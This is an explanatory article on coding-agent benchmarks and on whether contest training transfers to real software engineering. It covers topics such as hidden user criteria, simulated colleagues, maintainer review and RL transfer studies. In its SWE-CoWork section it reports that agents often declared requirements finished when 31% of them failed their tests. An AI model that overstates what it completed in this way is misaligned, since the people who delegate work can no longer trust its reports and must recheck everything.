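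None of the nine models passed every test for any program. That is a strict standard, since a copy with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would pass them all only 46% of the time. But the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Some models also used few of the 1,000 steps allowed. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 model calls per program.

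These were the models of May 2026, and newer ones may do much better. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a test of building whole repositories from scratch, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 15 of 17 tasks with OpenAI's Codex harness and scored at least 96% on the other two. This suggests that writing a large program from scratch is no longer the main obstacle, but the tasks differ from ProgramBench's, so it doesn't show how Astra would do there.

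### Requests from frustrated users

People who use coding agents rarely word their requests as carefully as contest setters do. Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities built Co-Design Bench from 26,314 real coding sessions. According to Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), the researchers looked for sessions in which users had to rephrase a request, keep sending instructions or undo the agent's changes by hand. Experts chose 273 tasks from these and wrote 2,331 hidden criteria for them, about 8.5 per task. Automated graders examined the code and tested each finished application in a browser.

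GPT-6 Astra did best of ten models. It met 69.9% of a task's criteria on average, but met all of them on only 26.4% of tasks. The table compares five of the models' scores on these tasks with their scores on Vals AI's olympiad problems.

| Model | IOI problems | Co-Design Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% | 16.5% |
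| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.2% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.6% | 6.6% |

The best and worst models on the contest problems are also the best and worst on the users' requests, and the rank correlation is 0.7. With only five models, that could easily be chance. Contest scores are also a very poor guide to the share of requests a model will complete. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nine-tenths of the olympiad problems but completed only one-seventh of the requests.

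Ordinary users probably get better results than these figures suggest. Menow's *Créer une application avec l'IA* notes that the researchers favoured difficult requests and fixed each one at the start, so no user could correct the agent along the way. Scores also depend on the harness. AI Founders' *Your Coding Agent Is 70% Done and 26% Finished* (2026) reports that changing it raised one model's score from 56% to 75%.

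Astra's success rate also depended heavily on the kind of change. It completed 41% of the small edits, whose instructions could come from images, recordings or documents, but only 17.9% of the changes it had to coordinate across a whole repository.

Splitting a request into steps seems to do little harm by itself. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in programming tools made by JetBrains, their employer. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in those, people switched between asking questions about the code, planning, reviewing and making changes. The researchers then ran a pilot in which agents worked through each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in several steps. This roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change how many tasks the agents solved. Unlike most comparisons between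 benchmarks, the pilot kept the tasks and tests the same.

### A company of simulated colleagues

The engineer with the invoice problem learned what she needed from the tax team. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a test in which agents must also get information from colleagues. It places an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only some things, and gives it 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an assignment starts with a handoff note of about 200 words. The requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues, as well as chat histories and old documents that may contradict one another.

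The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour, but Claude Opus 5.5 finished only seven assignments and GPT-6 Astra only eight.

Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions on a topic to the person responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it often didn't follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests. A manager would therefore have to recheck everything, which takes away some of the benefit of delegating.

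Xuan's results don't support blaming the low completion rate on missing information. When the experimenters gave Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but neither finished any more assignments.

*Take It From Here* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that take over a half-finished project. The agents had to work out the current requirements from the project's past conversations, in which later requests had overridden some earlier ones. Six combinations of model and harness each attempted 37 requested changes. Agents fully delivered the change in 11 of the 222 attempts (4.95%), and in only 18 (8.11%) when they received the correct requirements.

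### Why most of the work can be done and few tasks finished

The chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as with the five flawless IMO proofs. If a task has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To finish 90% of such tasks, it would need to meet each requirement about 99% of the time.

The same gap appears in other tests. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) cites results from Stripe's tests of agents on connecting software to its payment system. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Lv, 2026) introduces PACE, 43 tasks in which agents add features to established company software from a product requirements document. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports how well agents built 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests.

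| Test | Partial success | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| ViBench 2.0 | Up to 98% of test plans | Up to 65% of builds |
| Stripe Evals | Average score of 78.1% | 29.4% of runs |
| Co-Design Bench | Up to 69.9% of criteria | Up to 26.4% of tasks |
| PACE | Most scores from 52.1 to 78.1 | Up to 14.0% of tasks |
| SWE-CoWork | About 63% of tests | Under 8% of assignments |

Requirements aren't really independent, and this usually helps the agent. Astra met 69.9% of the criteria on Co-Design Bench and completed 26.4% of the tasks. If it had met each criterion independently with probability 0.699, it would have completed only about 5% of tasks, at 8.5 criteria per task. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, but even on the tasks it didn't complete, it met an average of about 59% of the criteria, since (69.9 − 26.4)/(100 − 26.4) is about 0.59.

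Clustered failures may also explain why complete information didn't help on SWE-CoWork. Suppose nearly every unfinished assignment contains at least one requirement that the agent gets wrong even when it knows exactly what to do. Telling it about the other requirements will raise its test score without finishing the assignment. The agent might fail in the way Lv found on PACE, where agents often wrote individual components but left some out or failed to connect them to the rest of the system. For example, an agent might write a correct function for exporting invoices but never add the button that runs it.

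Whether the partial or the complete score is more useful depends on who finishes the work and how easily they can see what is missing. An engineer who immediately sees that the button is missing may still find 90% of the change useful. If the missing part is a refund rule that nobody notices until the end of the year, the complete score is a better guide.

### How much of the gap is strict grading?

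The ICPC also uses all-or-nothing grading, and models do very well there, so strict grading can't fully explain the difference between contest scores and these results. A contest program usually has to do one thing correctly for many inputs, while the tasks above combine many separate requirements.

The best evidence that agents can meet a strict standard on large, unfamiliar code comes from SnowPR, a benchmark from the cloud data company Snowflake. It has 65 changes that Snowflake's engineers had already made and merged, nearly all in a private codebase with 17 million lines of code, not counting tests. The engineers' changes averaged 262 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in SWE-bench. To solve a task, an agent had to pass every graded test, on average about ten for new behaviour and 44 for existing behaviour. Snowflake's own agent, running on Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65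 tasks at least once in three attempts.

Snowflake was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution, but Claude Code and Cursor, two agents from other companies, matched the product's pass rate when using the same model. Models also couldn't have memorised the fixes from public code.

The number of attempts makes a bigger difference. If every task had a 64% chance of success on each independent attempt, an agent would solve about 95% of them at least once in three attempts, close to Snowflake's 62 out of 65. But it would succeed all three times on only 26%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so results are more consistent than this. On another Snowflake benchmark, for data engineering, the best agent passed 73.8% of tasks on an average attempt and 64.1% on all three. Three attempts are useful to someone who can tell which one worked. SnowPR uses hidden tests for this, but an engineer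 starting a new change doesn't have them.

Snowflake also chose its tasks carefully. Its largest search started with 13,965 changes from one month, which simple rules cut to 4,218. A language model then ranked these and rejected changes whose tests required more than a description could specify. AI agents inspected 384 of the top candidates and passed 84, and people reviewed every task built from them. Automatic checks confirmed that each description named the new classes and methods used in the hidden tests. The agents being tested therefore had to work in a huge codebase, but much as in a contest, they were told what was wanted.

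Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which also tests agents on private code, gave a much lower score. Its ten tasks come from codebases licensed from companies and cover jobs such as billing, tax calculations and moving customers to a new system. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. This figure isn't directly comparable with Snowflake's 95%, because the benchmark has very few tasks and Specific Labs counted single attempts. But the difference is large enough to show that knowing a test uses private company code gives a buyer little idea of what score to expect.

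Some low scores may still come from unfair tests. In *Take It From Here*, agents with the correct requirements produced code that built successfully 96.4% of the time and kept existing behaviour working 91.0% of the time, but passed the tests for the requested change only 9.0% of the time. The agents may have misunderstood nearly every change, or the tests may have checked for details that the requirements left out, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Someone would have to read the rejected code to find out. Unfair grading is less of a concern for PACE, where the grades agreed with an expert consensus 95.2% of the time.

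### What maintainers would merge

Tests can also be too lenient. Even when a change passes every test, a project's maintainers may reject it because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

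Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A merge rate of 34%, for example, became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

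Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem, others broke unrelated code, and many were just badly written. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Contests give no credit for readable code, so training a model mostly to pass their tests would do little to make its code readable, but METR didn't examine how training affected the models' coding style.

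The automatic tests rejected few good changes in this sample. METR also had the maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue. This check is too small to contradict OpenAI's audit of harder tasks.

METR doesn't regard its result as a fundamental limit on the models. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025.

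Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests newer models and grades their code changes against criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for merging them. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other changes get a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. Astra and Argon differ by 16.5 points here, although they had identical scores on Vals AI's olympiad problems. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in showing that software engineering remains unsolved, but this doesn't obviously favour one of these models over another.

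Strength in mathematics also didn't predict which model was best at software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, three points below Claude Fable 5.1.

### Living with the code

Engineers, unlike contestants, have to keep changing their programs. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* describes SlopCodeBench, in which Orlanski and colleagues had agents extend their own earlier code as the specification changed. One task began with a tool that searched Python code for exact text or simple patterns. Later versions had to search other languages, recognise the structure of the code and repair problems automatically. A design built only for Python could pass the first tests but make every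 later step harder.

The benchmark has 20 problems with a total of 93 stages, and no agent solved any problem from beginning to end. The best overall success rate under the strict standard was 17.2%, and success fell to 0.5% by the final stage. In 80% of runs, more and more of the code's complexity ended up in functions that were already too complicated. Agents' code was 2.2 times as wordy as the code in 48 human-maintained repositories. Researchers tracked 20 of those repositories over time and found that the quality of the code stayed about the same, while the agents' code kept getting worse.

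ViBench 2.0 gives a more favourable picture of long projects. Its products also grow through a series of requests, but the graders judge only the finished product, by using it in a browser. The best agents delivered a fully working product up to 65% of the time. Each product has 32 test plans on average, so an agent that passed each independently 98% of the time would deliver a fully working product 52% of the time. Over three releases of one family of models, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of each build fell by more than half. Replit, which produced the test, runs a service on which people build software with agents, and it uses the results to choose its models. Its customers may never look at the code, so if the quality declined as Orlanski and colleagues measured, they might not notice until a later change became difficult.

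Field studies can show whether higher benchmark scores help people get more done. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that this result is slightly less surprising given that code can pass tests but fail review, because somebody has to find and fix what the tests missed. Hua's study of merged changes also found no significant benefit from higher-scoring models. Neither study measured whether developers took on harder work than they would have without AI.

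## Does training on contest problems improve other skills?

The correlation among Vals AI's 22 models can't show whether contest training improves other skills, because developers often improve several skills at once. In a controlled test, researchers take two copies of one model, train only one on contest problems, and give both the same test of other work in the same harness. In a stricter version, they train the second copy for just as long on something else, because almost any extra training might help.

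Researchers also have to check whether the training only taught the model to format its answers correctly. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix GitHub issues. Its score on MATH, a set of school contest problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. But the grader had accepted only answers that followed the word "Answer:", and the original model often ignored this rule. When the researchers also accepted boxed answers, a common convention in mathematics, the original model scored 70.9% and the trained one still scored 73.7%, which reduced the gain from 10.5 points to 2.8.

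### Learning from an answer key

Developers usually train models on contest problems with reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight, and a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make solutions with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Each result applies to a whole solution, so the model gets no feedback on individual steps. Over thousands of problems, patterns that are more frequent in correct solutions, such as rechecking a calculation, become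 more common.

The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight solutions fail or all eight succeed. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) note in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that this happens 66% of the time when each attempt has a 5% chance of success. Contests suit this kind of training because they supply problems at every level of difficulty, with answers that a program can check. Mathematics answers are especially quick to check. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about four seconds to mark 1,024 of them and about nine minutes to test the same number of contest programs. Repository tasks also require a working copy of each project. Wei and colleagues avoided this requirement by scoring each fix on how closely its text matched the original programmer's, although this can give a low score to a correct fix written differently.

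Developers remove problems that are hard to grade reliably, which makes the training problems even tidier than those in a real contest. Chen and colleagues left out proofs and any mathematics question whose recorded answer disagreed with a strong model's most common answer. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes removing questions with contradictions, missing assumptions or more than one reading. These precautions are sensible because a wrong answer key would reward wrong reasoning. But training only on the remaining problems never rewards a model for identifying a flawed question or requesting clarification.

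### OpenAI's contest models

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several generations of models on contests and software tasks. OpenAI gave one model, o1-ioi, extra reinforcement learning on programming problems to prepare it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The table shows the paper's main results. HackerRank Astra is a set of 65 small software projects with several files each.

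| Model | Codeforces rating | HackerRank Astra, first attempt | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 50.9% | Starting point |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 60.9% | 8.1 points above GPT-4o |
| o1 | 1673 | 63.9% | 8.6 points above o1-preview |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | Not reported | Not reported |
| o1-ioi with hand-built strategy | 2214 | Not reported | Not reported |
| o3, early version | 2724 | Not reported | 22.8 points above o1 |

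Engineers built o1-ioi's strategy by hand specifically for contests. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and a set of random test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. At the 2024 olympiad, this strategy earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 programs chosen at random. A gold medal required about 360.

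A later version of o3 than the one in the table scored 395.64 on the same problems, also with 50 submissions. It used no such strategy and simply submitted the 50 programs on which it had spent the most computation. General training had replaced much of what the engineers had built by hand. During training, o3 had learned to check some of its work by writing a second program that was slow but obviously correct, then comparing the two programs' outputs on small inputs. For the task of counting break-even periods, the slow program would add up every period in a short list of days.

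OpenAI concludes that better reasoning also helps with real software tasks. The scores support this, but they don't show that contest practice caused the improvement. The models differ in total training and in the tools they learned to use, and OpenAI used much more computation to train o3 than o1. Contest gains also didn't reliably predict software gains. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the Codeforces rating rose by 450 points and the Astra score by 10 percentage points. From o1-preview to o1, the rating rose by 415 points, but the Astra score rose by only 3 percentage points.

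OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming problems, so the most useful comparison would have been between these two models. However, the paper gives no software engineering score for o1-ioi.

### Between mathematics and programming

The strongest evidence is for transfer between kinds of contest. When Chen and colleagues used only mathematics problems to train two models that could already reason at length, the models' programming scores rose too.

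| Model size | AIME 2025, before and after | LiveCodeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.0% to 53.6% | 37.6% to 44.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 50.2% to 67.4% | 53.1% to 58.9% |

The programming gains were between a third and a half as large as the mathematics gains, and they extended to every programming topic, including those with little mathematics. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports the same effect with different starting models. It is less certain that programming practice improves mathematics. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that it significantly improved AIME scores. But when Chen and colleagues followed the mathematics training with contest programming, the smaller model's score rose by 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and fell by 0.8 on AIME 2025. The earlier mathematics training may have left less to gain.

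Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that mathematics training could also harm programming performance. They used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruct model also trained to follow instructions. After mathematics training, the base model's average on two sets of short Python exercises fell from 67.5% to 60.6%, and the instruct model's fell from 72.9% to 65.8%. The base model's score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on one set, HumanEval, but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on the other, MBPP. Training on contest programming raised the instruct model's score on 500 MATH problems from 69.0% to 72.0%, but lowered the base model's from 56.4% to 50.8%.

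At least part of the damage comes from presentation, since Li and colleagues found that after programming practice the base model often wrote its mathematics answers in forms the grader couldn't read. The starting models may also matter, because Chen and colleagues' models had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's solutions. Chen and colleagues also measured programming with contest problems, where finding a method is a large part of the work, while HumanEval and MBPP depend more on turning a simple request into working code.

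Even when training on mathematics helps, the contest problems may not be the reason. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small base model gained about 20 points on the 500 MATH problems whichever subject it trained on, though mathematics helped most and puzzles least. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with rewards for answers that another model rated highly, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games still played them poorly but improved by 21.8% on algebra.

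If researchers had compared a contest-trained copy only with an untrained one, they would have attributed to contest problems gains that other training could have produced. These results are mostly from small models, though, which may benefit from almost any practice in writing out a solution. Some skills were also harder to improve by training on other kinds of problems. In *When Domains Interact*, scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless the model had practised logic or puzzles.

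### From contests to repositories

Two DeepSeek models provide a rough test of whether contest training helps with repository tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained from the same base model, and R1's reinforcement learning focused on contest mathematics and programming. Wei and colleagues list V3 at 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified and R1 at 49.2%, both with a harness called Agentless. The 7.2-point difference is probably too large to be chance on 500 tasks. However, R1's training also included material unrelated to contests. Agentless also guides a model through fixed steps, so the result is little evidence of whether R1 got better at exploring a codebase on its own.

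Reflection's report on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, comes closer to a direct test. Reflection trained Beam only on mathematics, science and contest programming from 26% to 52% of the way through its reinforcement-learning run. During this phase, its scores on software engineering benchmarks only "held their level", although the share of the contest programming problems it solved reliably rose from roughly 10% to 70% over the whole run. From 52% to 65% of the way through, Reflection trained it only on software engineering, and its science and programming scores didn't fall.

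The flat software scores suggest that a large amount of contest practice added little or nothing to Beam's repository skill. But Li and colleagues found that training on one subject can damage others, and contest practice may have prevented some of that damage, a benefit that flat scores wouldn't reveal. Reflection could have tested this by copying the model at the 26% mark and training the copy on something unrelated to contests or software. Beam had also probably practised software engineering earlier in the run, so contest practice might still help a model that hadn't.

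Beam got better at web search before Reflection added any search tasks to its training. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1% to 57.9%. That rise spans the contest phase, the software phase and a later period of mixed training, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Training on office tasks may transfer to repository work more readily than training on contest problems. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI cite an earlier experiment by their group, in which a model was trained on long office tasks that required several tools. The training included no software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Office and repository tasks both require an agent to keep track of a long job and use tools, whereas a model can solve a contest problem in one continuous chain of reasoning. The comparison with Beam is loose because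 the two experiments used different models.

### Practising on repositories instead

Researchers have more often tested the reverse, whether training on software engineering improves other skills. After reinforcement learning on GitHub issues, Wei and colleagues' Llama model improved from 61.9% to 75.5% at predicting the output of short programs, but its score on tasks that use software libraries didn't change. A second copy trained to imitate worked solutions reached 75.1% on the same test, so most of the gain didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

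Learning the required answer format may also account for much of the model's progress at fixing issues. When the researchers supplied the right files, the original model wrote its changes in that format only 12.2% of the time and fixed 5.4% of the issues. The trained model used the format 95.6% of the time and fixed 34.8%. Among correctly formatted answers, the success rate was about 44% before training and 36% after. These rates don't show that the original model was the better programmer, since it may have managed the format mainly on easy issues, but they are a reason not to read the sixfold increase in score as an equal increase in skill.

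Mehta and colleagues trained a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. On the repository tasks, the model earned part of the reward for each requirement it met, but nothing if it broke any existing behaviour. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for larger features. On SWE-Marathon, where tasks can run for hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one.

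For tasks that the model solved only after training, Mehta and colleagues compared its earlier and later attempts. Before training, its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. The model tended to overlook a requirement, test only cases that its code already handled, or break something that had worked before. The researchers think it mainly learned to finish its work, since it already had most of the technical knowledge.

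Surge AI sells training tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. The study also didn't include a copy of the model trained on 1,700 contest problems, which would have shown whether contests teach the same habits more cheaply.

Mathematicians' work includes looking for counterexamples, and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model to do this raised its score on the 500 MATH problems from 13% to 65%. The model gained 42 of those 52 points by imitating worked examples, before any reinforcement learning. The starting score is suspiciously low, since Li and colleagues' base model scored 56.4% on the same problems before they trained it. The researchers say they included no examples in the test's answer format, but the model may still have learned to finish its solutions and state an answer clearly.

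### Separating the idea from the code

A contest score combines several skills, so even a successful transfer experiment may not show which of them improved. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, measured two of these skills separately by giving 19 models 83 programming-contest problems under three conditions. In the first, a model wrote a program directly. In the second, it wrote a plan and then a program that followed it. In the third, it received a plan written by an expert who had set or tested the problem.

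For the break-even task, an expert's plan would be to keep a running total and count pairs of equal totals. A model that succeeds only when given the plan probably lacked the idea. A model that has the plan but stores the answer in a number type too small to hold it has failed at writing the code.

| Model | No plan | Its own plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
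| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

Giving the models an expert's plan raised their average score by 14.5 points, but they still failed on 62% of problems. On the hardest third, the plan raised the average only from 8.0% to 16.5%. These models therefore had serious trouble writing correct code even when they had the right idea, though most of them are now well behind the best models.

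The separation is imperfect. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own plans than with an expert's, perhaps because writing a plan gave it more time to think. An expert may also leave out details that seem obvious to a strong contestant, so some models in the third condition could have failed because they didn't complete the idea. Hadhoud and colleagues tested only finished models, but researchers could run these three conditions before and after contest training. If the score without a plan rose towards the score with an expert's plan, the model would have become better at finding ideas. If both scores rose together, it would have become better at writing code.

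### Which skills carry over

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models trained to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from several candidates also got better at choosing between programs. Training on programs helped little with mathematics. One suggested reason is that program tests are less reliable than mathematics answer keys. The experiment tested only choosing between finished answers, whereas an engineer also has to decide which parts of a system a change might affect.

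The table gives a judgement for each skill, based on the experiments above.

| Skill | Does contest training improve it in other work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an idea | Doubtful | Mathematics practice helps with contest programming, but no experiment isolated the ideas |
| Carrying out long deductions | Shown for other problems with checkable answers | Gains of 6 to 7 points on LiveCodeBench, though other training may work nearly as well |
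| Checking one's own work | Shown from mathematics to contest programs, untested in repositories | Training in selecting correct answers |
| Writing correct code | Doubtful | Mathematics practice raised scores on some programming tests and lowered them on others |
| Navigating files | Untested on its own | Beam's flat software scores suggest little benefit |
| Asking for missing information | Untested | Developers remove incomplete problems from the training sets |

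The best-supported improvement is in long deductions, probably because reinforcement learning rewards them directly. Chen and colleagues gradually raised the maximum solution length from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and introduced harder problems, which allowed and encouraged the model to reason for longer. Research also needs long deductions, but none of these experiments measured performance on research-level proofs before and after contest training.

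### How general was OpenAI's IMO method?

After OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO, the three researchers who led the effort said their methods had little that was specific to olympiads. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sheryl Hsu says "there's nothing that's very bespoke to IMO here". The team had worked on reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to check automatically, on letting a model think for longer, and on running several agents in parallel. They chose to have proofs written in ordinary language because they wanted methods that would also work on problems nobody can formalise.

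The history of OpenAI's programming models makes this plausible, since o3 did better without contest-specific methods than o1-ioi did with them. But a general method can still produce a narrow skill. The same reinforcement-learning procedure could be used to teach a model chess or tax law, but practising chess wouldn't teach it tax law. When the interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Alexander Wei replied that the team had focused on general techniques and was excited to use them in other fields. Noam Brown said building them into OpenAI's other models would take time. Both were describing plans for the techniques rather than tests of what the IMO model could already do.

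OpenAI's later work on open problems fits the claim well, and it came sooner than the team seemed to expect. Wei called the gap between contest problems and research "very intimidating", because a research breakthrough might take 1,500 hours of thought instead of an hour and a half. Ten months later, another OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. If OpenAI trained that model with the same techniques, they were general enough for research. Outsiders can't confirm this, because Brown declined to describe the parallel agents in detail and nobody has published a comparison of models with and without these techniques.

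The interview includes one informal test outside contests. A mathematics professor at Stanford had been sending Brown the same hard problem each time OpenAI released a reasoning model, and the answer was always wrong. The IMO model couldn't solve it either, but it indicated that it had failed, as it did on the olympiad's sixth problem. If this skill carries over from contests, it would help mathematicians decide whether to trust an answer, but this is a single case that OpenAI itself reported.
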